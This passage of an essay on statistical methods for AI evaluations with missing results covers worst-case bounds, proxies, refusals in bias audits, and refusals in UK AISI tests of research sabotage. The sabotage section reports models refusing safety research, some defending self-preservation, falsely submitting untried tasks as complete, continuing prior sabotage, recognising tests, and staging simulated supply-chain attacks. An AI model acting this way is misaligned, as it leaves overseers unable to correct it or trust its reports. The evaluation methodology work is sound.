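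The uncorrected filter ranks first on plain accuracy and last on both of the other scores. These differences don't reflect differences in knowledge, because all three worst-case ranges must contain the same full-set rate, which therefore lies between 46% and 75%. When a model chooses which questions to answer, a single score combines its knowledge with its ability to make that choice, so an evaluator who wants to compare models' knowledge needs information about the skipped questions.

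The learned selector is better at abstaining than the corrected filter, since it shows more answers and a larger share of them are right. Its advantage was statistically significant on TriviaQA. Its good abstention didn't carry over to NQ-Open, which Terven and colleagues did not use for training. There, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong and its penalty score was −1.2, worse than the score of 0 for always abstaining. Grading errors account for part of this result. The software accepted only exact matches with a list of answers, and a partial human review found right answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the score to −0.4, close enough to 0 that the selector may be no worse than always abstaining.

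### Re-asking a random sample

Re-asking every skipped question is often affordable for a multiple-choice test but can be too expensive if experts have to grade the answers or each task takes hours to run. Double sampling, which Coppock, Gerber and colleagues studied in 2017, requires re-asking only a random sample of the skipped questions.

Suppose an evaluator takes 200 of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped and tells it to give its best guess. It answers 190 of them and gets 20 right. Counting the other ten as failures and then as successes gives a success rate of between 10% and 15% on the sample. As the model skipped 52% of the test, its full-set rate is between:

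22% + 52% × 10% = 27.2%

22% + 52% × 15% = 29.8%

The range is now 2.6 points wide instead of 52. Its width is the share of questions the model skipped the first time multiplied by the share of the sample it still doesn't answer.

Sampling error adds about 2 points at each end, but the lower limit would still be about 25%, the highest rate that o4-mini could have. A sample of 800 would halve the sampling error but wouldn't narrow the 2.6-point range unless the model also answered a larger share of the questions.

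The sample has to be random. If the evaluator re-asked only the questions that looked answerable, the result would probably be too high.

### Using an imperfect proxy

Sometimes the model can't be asked the questions again, for example because its developer has withdrawn it. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, instead use a proxy, a measurement that is available for every item and related to the missing outcome. In their main example, the outcome is a customer's rating of a support chat. Many customers never give one, but the company has the transcripts, and a language model can judge from each transcript how well the chat went.

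The method assumes that among items with the same true outcome and the same recorded characteristics, the proxy is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. Among customers who would give four stars, for instance, the language model's judgements should be distributed the same way for those who left a rating as for those who didn't. The proxy doesn't have to be accurate. Even a random number would meet this condition, though it would add no information.

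For model B, which answered 60 of 100 items and got 48 right, the proxy could be whether a second model gets the item right. Suppose the second model is right on 36 of the 48 items that B got right (75%), on 3 of the 12 that B got wrong (25%), and on 18 of the 40 that B skipped (45%). Let g be the share of skipped items that B would have got right. If the assumption holds, then:

g × 75% + (1 − g) × 25% = 45%

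This gives g = 40%, so B would have got 16 of the 40 skipped items right, and its full-set rate is 64%. The solution is unique because B can only be right or wrong on an item, and the second model does better on items with one of those outcomes than on items with the other.

With more than two possible outcomes, the same kind of proxy gives a range for the average. Suppose graders score essays 1, 2 or 3, and an automatic check passes 20% of the essays that score 1, 30% of those that score 2 and 80% of those that score 3. If it passes 40% of the ungraded essays, those essays could be two thirds 1s and one third 3s, with an average of 1.67. They could also be 80% 2s and 20% 3s, with an average of 2.2. Every other possible mixture has an average between 1.67 and 2.2, whereas without the check the average could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong find such limits with linear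 programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under constraints. They also allow several proxies at once, which can narrow the range further.

In tests on partly artificial data from real customer-service chats, the intervals were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Once the rating itself was known, the transcript measurements added little or no information about who would leave one, which supports the assumption in that setting.

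The assumption is harder to defend for abstentions. Even among the items that B would get right, the ones it skips are probably harder than the ones it answers, and the second model is likely to be less accurate on them. Suppose the second model would be right on 60% of the skipped items that B would get right, and on 15% of those B would get wrong. With the same 45%, g is then 67%, and B's full-set rate rises from 64% to about 75%. Recording each item's difficulty would help, because the assumption would then have to hold only among items of similar difficulty.

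Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also show how to test how much a conclusion depends on the assumption. The analyst allows the odds that an outcome is missing to vary with the proxy by up to a chosen factor, then recalculates the bounds. A larger factor widens the bounds, and the analyst can report the factor at which the conclusion no longer holds.

### Estimates that assume missing at random

Many analysts want a single estimate and assume that results are missing at random once they have taken recorded characteristics into account. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study the "doubly robust" estimator, a common choice for this situation. It uses two models of the data, one to predict each item's outcome and one to predict the chance that the outcome is recorded. The estimate for the full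 set is the average over all items of:

predicted outcome + (recorded outcome − predicted outcome) / chance of being recorded

The second term is zero for items without a recorded outcome. For the others, it corrects errors in the predictions, giving more weight to the kinds of items that are usually missing.

The history and chemistry example from the first section shows why the method is called doubly robust. B answered 40 of 50 history items and got 36 right, and answered 20 of 50 chemistry items and got 12 right. If skipping is unrelated to success within each subject, its full-set rate is 75%. Suppose an analyst wrongly predicts an 80% success rate in both subjects, which would mean 80 right answers in total. The chances of being recorded are 80% for history and 40% for chemistry, so the corrections are:

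history: (36 − 32) / 0.8 = +5

chemistry: (12 − 16) / 0.4 = −10

The estimate is 80 + 5 − 10 = 75 right answers, which is correct. If the analyst instead predicts the success rates correctly, at 90% and 60%, but uses the wrong probabilities that answers are recorded, both corrections are zero and the estimate is again 75. The method fails only if the predicted success rates and the recording probabilities are both wrong.

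Zeng and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on 81,937 messages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people had rated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some ratings, with a probability that depended on the message's content, its language and its writer's role, and then tried to recover the true averages. The averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but for humour the confidence interval still missed the true average until the researchers accounted for how messages in the same conversation tend to be alike. The same problem can arise in a test with many questions about one document or topic.

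Zeng and colleagues hid the ratings according to characteristics that they then gave to the estimator, so this experiment shows that the method works when its assumption is true. It can't show that the assumption is true for abstentions. If a model skips the harder questions within each subject, the estimate will be too high.

Recording the model's confidence does not solve this if a filter withholds every answer below a strict confidence cut-off, as the filters in Terven and colleagues' experiment do. Questions with the same confidence should be about equally hard for the model, but the method also requires every kind of item to have some chance of an answer. With no answers below the cut-off, evaluators cannot estimate success on those questions. An evaluator who controls the filter could let through a small random share of those answers, which would supply the missing information without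 re-asking any questions.

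## A bias audit that discards refusals

Researchers who test chatbots for bias often delete refusals before scoring the remaining answers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which language models edit people's text, removes refusals "to avoid biasing our results". But if a model refuses prompts about one group more often than prompts about another, deleting the refusals hides that difference.

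*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what discarding refusals removes from a bias audit. Three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) received prompts about American or North Korean people with a mental health condition, either current or in remission. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what someone should do in a setting such as housing assistance or caregiving. Each set produced 360 responses, 60 from each model for each nationality.

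Their filter deletes any response that contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that has fewer than 50 characters. After checks by hand, it had found 154 refusals, all from Llama:

| Prompts | Llama refused, North Korean | Llama refused, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The 95% intervals for the ratios are 1.5 to 3.3 and 1.5 to 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

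### Putting the refusals back

Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with seven instruments: two lists of biased or hateful words (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a classifier for toxic comments (toxic-bert) and four language-model judges. They first scored the 566 remaining responses, then added the 154 refusals.

| Instrument | Refusals flagged, feelings | Refusals flagged, actions |
|---|---|---|
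| toxic-bert | 0% | 0% |
| Bias-Lexicon | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral judge | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 judge (4.3B) | 86% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 judge (1B) | 98% | 99% |
| HurtLex | 100% | 100% |
| HurtLex without the entry "can" | 21% | 25% |

The first four instruments rated most refusals as clean. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so their flags provide little information about refusals.

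Counting refusals as unflagged makes the group with more refusals look better treated. The Mistral judge's published ratios for the feelings prompts imply that it flagged 34 of the 137 surviving responses about North Koreans (25%) and 8 of the 160 about Americans (5%), a ratio of 4.96. It flagged one of the 63 refusals, which was about an American. With the refusals included, the counts are 34 of 180 (19%) and 9 of 180 (5%), and the ratio falls to 3.78. The Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03. Llama had refused nearly all the action prompts about North Koreans, so including refusals lowered Bias-Lexicon's ratio on those prompts from 0.98 to 0.81, which made North Koreans appear to be treated better than Americans instead of equally.

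HurtLex seemed to be an exception. Including refusals raised its ratio from 0.79 to 1.18 on the feelings prompts and from 0.92 to 1.50 on the action prompts. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in HurtLex, so any refusal containing "can't" produced a match. A refusal worded "I'm unable to help" would not have. Scores depend on length, so one match in a seven-word refusal counts for more than several in a long answer. When Kashif and colleagues deleted the entry for "can", the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

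The Llama judge occasionally identified the real problem, which was unequal service. Its explanations gave that reason for ten of the 17 refusals it flagged. But it gave the same reason for some refusals about Americans, because it scored one response at a time and could not compare refusal rates between groups. A more accurate judge or a panel of judges would have the same limitation if each judge scored responses one by one.

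### What Llama might have said

An analyst could instead calculate worst-case bounds on Llama's flag rate, the share of its responses that an instrument would flag if Llama answered every prompt. As before, the width for each group is its unscored share:

| Prompts | Width, North Korean | Width, American | Width of bounds on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 72 points | 33 points | 105 points |
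| Actions | 97 points | 55 points | 152 points |

Only two of Llama's 60 responses to the action prompts about North Koreans remain after the audit discards refusals. If an instrument flags neither, the flag rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 0% to 97%, and if it flags both, anywhere from 3% to 100%. The audit therefore contains almost no information about what Llama would say in these cases.

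When the two unscored shares add up to more than 100%, no pattern of scores can show which group has the higher flag rate. Suppose an instrument flagged all 17 scored feelings responses about North Koreans and none of the 40 about Americans. The North Korean rate could be as low as 17 out of 60 (28%), and the American rate as high as 20 out of 60 (33%). Trimming wouldn't help much either. On the action prompts, it would leave the analyst with only two of Llama's 27 American responses, even if Llama answered the American version of every prompt whose North Korean version it answered.

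Combining the three models gives a more useful result, because Gemma and Mistral answered every prompt. On the feelings prompts, the Mistral judge's flag rate is between 19% and 43% for North Koreans and between 4% and 16% for Americans. The rate for North Koreans is therefore 3 to 38 percentage points higher in this sample, however the judge would have scored the answers Llama refused to give. This result describes the three models' combined output and doesn't show whether Llama's own answers are biased.

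### Missing result or outcome

Kashif and colleagues argue that the unequal refusals are a harm in their own right, because one group receives worse service. They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers the model does give. They also suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In the feelings set, 28 of the 160 surviving American responses did this, compared with 8 of the 137 North Korean ones, so the model hedged more often for the American group and refused more often for the North Korean group.

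When someone asks Llama what help a tenant should get and it refuses, the refusal is the complete outcome for that person. The refusal rates therefore measure the unequal treatment directly, with no need for bounds, as the decline rates did in Arnold and colleagues' urn game. Treating refusals as missing data is useful for a different question, which is what the model would say if it refused less. A developer who plans to retrain Llama to refuse less needs to know this, because users would then see the answers it now withholds. Some researchers try to obtain withheld answers for this purpose.

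Research on policing draws a similar distinction. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, studied records that include only the people whom officers stopped. If officers need stronger grounds to stop a white person, the white people in the records will tend to pose a greater threat, and a comparison of how much force officers used will understate bias against minorities. Ignoring bias in the stops suggests that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people in New York's records were discriminatory. After correcting for it, Knox and colleagues estimate 39%. (Their *Corrigendum* (2026) slightly changes some other estimates but none of the conclusions.)

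Knox and colleagues point out that the force used on someone whom officers never stopped is zero rather than undefined. Likewise, a refused user receives zero help. A refusal may also contain no biased text, so a clean score is defensible as a measure of how much biased text a model produces, but it is misleading when readers take it as evidence of equal treatment. Police records don't include the people officers saw and let go, whereas a bias auditor who keeps the refusals knows exactly how many there were.

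A higher refusal rate can protect a group or harm it, depending on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for abusive text about 41 groups, changing only the group's name. The models refused more often when the targets were Mexicans or transgender people than when they were Americans or men, so the groups with fewer refusals had less protection. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos, which deprived users of legitimate help.

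Half of the action prompts in Kashif and colleagues' audit are phrased as helping the person and half as declining to help. Refusing to discuss the second kind may hurt nobody. Based on the totals, Llama must have refused at least 28 of the 30 North Korean prompts about helping, but it could have refused anywhere from 3 to 30 of the American versions. Separate refusal rates for the two phrasings would make the evidence of harm much clearer. Kashif and colleagues also acknowledge that mentioning North Korea may trigger caution about sanctions, which would be a different problem from prejudice against North Koreans.

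AI companies already include refusals in some of their bias tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives models matching requests from opposing political sides and reports refusals separately from even-handedness. Refusal rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts unjustified refusals as one of five kinds of bias in an overall score. Separate reporting is more informative, since a combined score can improve while refusals become more unequal. But a single refusal rate for each model doesn't show whether it treats both sides equally, because a 5% rate could mean equal refusals on both sides or refusals on only one.

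### When software misreads a refusal

Both refusal rates and bounds depend on correctly separating refusals from answers. Kashif and colleagues' original filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe. Twenty of Llama's refusals to the North Korean action prompts used a curved apostrophe, so the filter counted them as answers. This error reduced Llama's recorded refusals to prompts about North Koreans from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

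The same error distorts the content scores. Suppose an instrument flagged both real answers and none of the 20 misread refusals. Llama would appear to have answered 22 prompts instead of two, and its flag rate among answers would drop from 100% to 9%. The worst-case bounds for all 60 prompts would shrink from 3–100% to 3–67% without any new information about Llama's views.

Errors in the two directions have different consequences for worst-case bounds, as model B from the running example shows:

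| Sorting error | Answered | Right | Answered-only rate | Worst-case bounds on the full-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48–88% |
| Five refusals read as wrong answers | 65 | 48 | 74% | 48–83% |
| Five right answers read as refusals | 55 | 43 | 78% | 43–88% |

Mistaking answers for refusals makes the bounds wider than necessary, though they still contain the true rate, whereas mistaking refusals for answers makes them too narrow, and B's true rate could be outside them. These mistakes also affect trimming bounds. If A answers everything B answers, the error in the second row changes the range for B minus A from −20 to +25 points to about −23 to +15.

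An evaluator who is unsure whether refusals and answers were sorted correctly can allow for a limited share of errors, as Horowitz and Manski did with contaminated data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, lists later work on misclassified outcomes. If up to five of B's 65 apparent answers could be refusals that the grader marked as wrong answers, the upper bound rises by five points, back to 88%. In a bias audit, where a refusal usually goes unflagged, the same allowance raises the upper bound on the flag rate.

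The allowance may need to be large. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 common refusal phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged about four answers as refusals. Using it would therefore give a refusal rate of about 29%, when the true rate was 47%. A language model fine-tuned to recognise refusals found 93% of them.

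Phrase matching works better for some models than others. In Kashif and colleagues' audit, all 54 feelings responses that opened with one of the phrases were refusals, and a search for other wordings found no other refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) offers a likely reason. It reports that 77% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals gave no explanation, and that older models like it often used a standard formula. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. A phrase list that works for Llama may miss many refusals from a newer model.

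### Refusals that come from a filter

Some refusals never appear in a model's text at all. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models and distinguished three sources of refusal: a provider's filter on the request, the model's own reply, and a filter on the finished output. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the provider's filter blocked another 794 requests, 517 of them on prompts that the benchmarks label as harmless. GPT-5 mini had no blocks. The comparison between the two models depends heavily on what counts as a refusal:

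| Measure of refusal | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phrases | 7.0% | 32.8% |
| Written refusals, according to two judges | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| Written refusals and filter blocks, as a share of all prompts | 20.7% | 20.9% |

GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, so phrase matching overstated its refusals. Opus 5 tended to decline conversationally, in wording that the phrases missed. GPT-5 mini refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 when measured by phrase matching, but the two models' actual refusal rates across all the prompts are almost the same.

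Evaluators who keep the blocked items can at least report the lower end of the worst-case range, as *EnigmaForge* does when it labels heavily filtered models' scores as lower bounds. Claude Fable 5.1's task completion rate could be anywhere from about 1.7% to about 99.3%, because the filter blocked nearly all its attempts.

When an older model answers a flagged request in place of Claude Fable 5, the result doesn't measure Fable 5. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that this happened at least once in 27.6% of 801 trials. Estimating Fable 5's own success rate means treating those trials as unscored, even though each has a recorded result, which makes the worst-case bounds 27.6 percentage points wide. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the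 logs to find out which model had answered.

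## A test for research sabotage in which models refuse the task

Some safety tests check whether a model deliberately does a task badly. A model that refuses the task cannot do this, so a model that refuses often can finish the test with no recorded sabotage, even if it would have sabotaged the tasks it refused.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

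### Four assistants in a simulated company

Each task asked the assistant to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, for example by writing training data or summarising experiments. Sabotage meant deliberately doing this badly, often in a way that would bring that model closer to the assistant's own values. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

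A language-model grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the assistant had a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused, Opus 4.1 did so much less, and GPT-5 rarely or never did. For the two models that refused most, the rates depended mainly on the aim of the research:

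| Change to the test | Opus 4.5 refusals | Sonnet 4.5 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A safety aim, such as reducing self-preservation, instead of a general one, such as better maths | Many more | Many more |
| The AI under study is the assistant itself | No overall change | No overall change |
| No instruction to the evaluator to look for misbehaviour | Slightly more | Fewer |
| The assistant reasons in writing before it acts | Somewhat fewer | Little change |

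The comparison between the four models is slightly uneven. Souly and colleagues chose the safety aims after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 behaved, so the tasks lean towards subjects that trigger reactions in those two models.

### What a count of zero means

According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, such tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, whereas capability tests establish what it can do. A refusal is therefore a complete result for the current model. A refused task contains no sabotage, so the sabotage rate over all tasks is zero regardless of the number of refusals. The refusals are still a problem, because the safety research doesn't get done.

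As in the bias audit, the refused tasks are unscored only if the question is what the model would do if it attempted them. In that case, the worst-case bounds on its sabotage rate run from zero to the share of tasks it refused.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in a later round of UK AISI testing, Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research tasks in 62% of interactions, Opus 4.5 in 60% and Opus 4.6 in 26%. UK AISI has found no sabotage by any of the three, so the bounds on their sabotage rates are 0–62%, 0–60% and 0–26%.

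The upper limits are correct only if a model would have sabotaged every task it refused and sabotaged none that it accepted, which is hard to believe. But it isn't safe to assume that the refused tasks are like the accepted ones. The models often refused because they objected to the research, sometimes stating that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping. A model that objects to a task has more reason to sabotage it, although one that states its objection has at least been open about it.

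A few of the refused tasks led to attempts. When Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 worked alone, they often submitted a task as complete without attempting it. Automatic messages then asked them to continue, and after two or three of these the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started work. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in these runs either. This resembles re-asking skipped questions, but the sample isn't random, because it contains only the tasks on which the models changed their minds, which may be the ones they objected to least.

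The condition "if it took on the tasks" also needs a definition. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a UK AISI researcher with a real coding project, then agreed after the researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. Attempts made after an explanation are still evidence about the same model, but retraining creates a different model, which might accept more tasks because it no longer objects to them.

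### Sampling error when nothing happens

The usual margin of error fails when the count is zero, because the formula for the standard error also gives zero. Suppose instead that a model sabotages a share p of the tasks it attempts. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

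The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were any higher, a test this size would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

UK AISI's later test has 297 scenarios. If a model ran each of them once and refused at the rates above, the limits would be:

| Model | Refused | Tasks attempted | Upper limit for attempted tasks | Worst-case bounds if it took on all 297 |
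|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 113 | 2.7% | 0–62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 119 | 2.5% | 0–60% |
| Opus 4.6 | 26% | 220 | 1.4% | 0–26% |
| A model that refuses nothing | 0% | 297 | 1.0% | 0% |

The upper limit for the model as it stands is 3/297, or about 1%, in every row, because refused tasks count as results. The worst-case bounds in the last column apply only to these 297 tasks. For a larger pool of similar tasks, sampling error would raise Sonnet 4.5's upper limit from 62% to about 67%.

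An assumption about the refused tasks gives a range between these extremes. If the refused tasks carry at most ten times the risk of the attempted ones, the overall limit is about 17% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.6. The results don't support a factor of ten over any other, but a developer can work out which factor would make the risk unacceptable and then consider whether that factor is plausible.

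A test of this size would probably miss very rare sabotage. A model that sabotages one attempted task in 1,000 would show no sabotage in 113 attempts about 89% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, or about 7,900 tasks at Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but UK AISI's scenarios reuse a smaller set of aims and methods. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the aim, and there were ten aims, the test would give only ten independent results and the upper limit would be 26%. The limits also assume that graders catch all sabotage. If they catch half, the limits for attempted tasks double. Souly and colleagues say their grader is hard to tune without confirmed cases of sabotage, and its true detection rate is unknown for the same reason.

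### Rewinding after a refusal

The simulation runs on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic that allows the evaluator to rewind a conversation and try a different approach. The evaluator often does this when the assistant refuses or mentions that it may be in a test. One task can therefore have several branches, some with a refusal and some with an attempt. Souly and colleagues summarise them in three ways:

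- *Last branch* records what happened in the final version of the conversation.
- *Any branch* records whether something happened in at least one version.
- *Average over branches* records the share of a task's versions in which it happened.

The three can differ a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests at random, and the evaluator rewinds after each refusal, up to twice. In 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

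| What the model does | Tasks | Refusal on last branch | Refusal on any branch | Average over branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 600 | No | No | 0 |
| Refuses once, then accepts | 240 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Refuses twice, then accepts | 96 | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| Refuses three times | 64 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| **Refusal rate** | 1,000 | 6.4% | 40% | 24.8% |

The last-branch rate mostly reflects how well the evaluator can find a version the model accepts. It falls as the evaluator makes more attempts, even if the model is no less likely to refuse any given version.

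Rewinding also changes the bounds on sabotage. If only the first request counts, the model in the example attempts 600 tasks, and the worst-case range is 0–40%. If the last branch counts, it attempts 936, and the range is 0–6.4%. The narrower range is valid for the tasks as the evaluator finally presented them, but it is valid for the original tasks only if the new approach left the work itself unchanged, as when the evaluator only adds an explanation.

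When Souly and colleagues told their evaluator to look for misbehaviour, it sometimes changed harmless tasks in ways that made them more worrying. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. The assistants sometimes refused the changed task. The researchers therefore removed the instruction from some of the general research tasks.

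For sabotage, they report whether the grader flagged any branch. This is the cautious choice because if the grader flags no branch of any task, the other two measures are also zero. The sampling limit should still be based on the number of tasks, not branches, because branches of the same task share much of their history.

When the assistant worked alone, the evaluator also had to send at least five reminders before rewinding, which gave the assistant more chances to reconsider within one branch. This difference in rules could explain part of any difference in refusal rates between assistants working alone and those working with a user.

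### Later models that rarely refuse

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model worked alone on complete tasks. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused almost nothing, and the researchers again found no spontaneous sabotage.

Those two models attempted almost every scenario, whereas at Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate they would have attempted about 113 of the 297. The worst-case range is therefore very narrow, and most of the remaining statistical uncertainty is sampling error. Their results are much stronger evidence than a result of zero from a model that refuses most of the tasks.

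Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports the company's own test of single coding requests related to safety research. Opus 4.6 refused 12% of them and Mythos Preview refused 18%, whereas in UK AISI's tests refusals fell from 26% to near zero between the two models. Most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial, meaning it offered to do the parts it considered safe. The completed part of a task could still contain sabotage, so only the rest is unscored. The bounds from one test therefore don't apply to another with different requests or a different rule for partial refusals.

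They may not carry over to the released model either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the final version refused somewhat fewer harmless requests than the version UK AISI had tested.

UK AISI also studied this rare behaviour more directly by giving each model a task history in which an earlier assistant had already begun to sabotage the work, then observing whether the model continued. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Multiplying Mythos Preview's 7% by the 1% upper limit on starting sabotage would not show that completed sabotage is extremely rare, because the 7% measures how the model responds to another system's sabotage. A model that had begun the sabotage itself would probably be more likely to continue.

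A score of zero for research sabotage also doesn't rule out other kinds of misbehaviour. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Models that recognise the test

Worst-case bounds account only for missing results. If a model recognises an evaluation and behaves better because of it, its recorded results can differ from those it would produce outside the test, and the bounds don't cover that difference.

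Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. When they simulated ordinary coding tasks this way, models could barely distinguish the simulations from real use. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests, largely because the work was unusually sensitive. The researchers point out that this matters less if models would be just as likely to classify similar work in a real company as a test, since the results would then still represent their behaviour there. Nobody can check this yet, because few models, if any, have done such work.

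Counting the runs in which a model says it may be in a test doesn't measure well how often it suspects one. Opus 4.6 raised the possibility in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either of the others. Anthropic also found high rates of evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not state. Rewinding makes the count even less reliable, because the evaluator may stop at a branch where it fails to notice the model's suspicion.

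An analyst could treat a run as unscored whenever the model recognised the test. If this applied only to runs in which the model mentioned the test, it would add at most 2.3 points to Opus 4.6's range of 0–26%. If it also applied to silent recognition, every run might be unscored, and the range would then be 0–100%.

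## Experiments on working with AI in which people leave tasks undone

Like models, people in experiments may leave tasks undone, because they run out of time, go home early or avoid work that they would have to do without AI. If this happens after random assignment, an analyst can calculate trimming bounds. In a 2026 experiment at a clothing retailer, those bounds supported one of the two findings on work quality. In another experiment, software developers held tasks back before random assignment. The recorded data can then look complete, with no missing tasks from which to calculate trimming bounds.

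### Two tasks at a company training day

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, report an experiment at a one-day training event for 388 employees of Gap Inc. They formed 194 pairs and randomly assigned half to each arm. Everyone could use Copilot, an AI assistant from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The arms differed only in how people were to use it:

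| Task | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| First, in pairs: a one-page plan for adopting AI in their department | Work in any way they liked | Meet by video, talk the plan through, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript |
| Second, alone: a response to three concerns about AI at the company | Standard training in Copilot's features | Training that presented AI as a "thought partner" |

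GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22 points and the responses out of 20. Many people handed in nothing, especially in the treatment arm:

| Task | Handed in, control | Handed in, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93 of 97 pairs (96%) | 71 of 97 pairs (73%) |
| Second | 123 of 194 people (63%) | 87 of 194 people (45%) |

Pairs had 30 minutes for the first task, and those in the treatment arm had to connect and talk before Copilot could draft anything. Some never connected. Even among the treatment pairs that handed in a plan and reported how they had worked, 23 of 62 had been unable to meet. The second task was the last exercise of the event, and people in both arms left before or during it. Farach and colleagues suggest that the treatment arm was more tired or frustrated after its harder first task, but they are less sure of the reason than they are for the first task.

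### Why the result for the first task survives

Among the plans that pairs handed in, the treatment arm averaged 10.68 points and the control arm 15.63, a difference of −4.96 before rounding. Suppose the video protocol stopped some pairs from finishing and never helped a pair to finish. Apart from chance, 22 of the 93 control plans then came from pairs that would have handed in nothing under the protocol. As with the Job Corps wages, the analyst drops that share (22/93, or 23.7%) from one end of the control arm's scores and then from the other:

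| Control plans included | Control average | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.6 | −4.96 |
| All but the lowest-scoring 23.7% | 17.7 | −7.01 |
| All but the highest-scoring 23.7% | 14.0 | −3.34 |

The 95% intervals are −8.70 to −5.46 for the lower bound and −5.24 to −1.62 for the upper bound, so the effect stays negative after allowing for sampling error.

The upper bound would be below zero for any set of scores with these averages and hand-in rates, because the gap between the arms is too large for trimming to close. Even if all 22 trimmed plans had scored the maximum of 22 points, the other 71 would still average 13.7, three points more than the treatment arm.

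The conclusion also doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of one-directional selection. Only four control pairs handed in nothing, so at most about 4% of pairs could have finished with the protocol but not without it. Worst-case bounds, which don't need this assumption, are also negative. Giving every missing plan the lowest possible score (2) and then the highest (22) puts the difference for all 194 pairs between −7.5 and −1.4 points, although sampling error would extend the upper end to about zero. These bounds assume that each unwritten plan has a definite but unobserved score.

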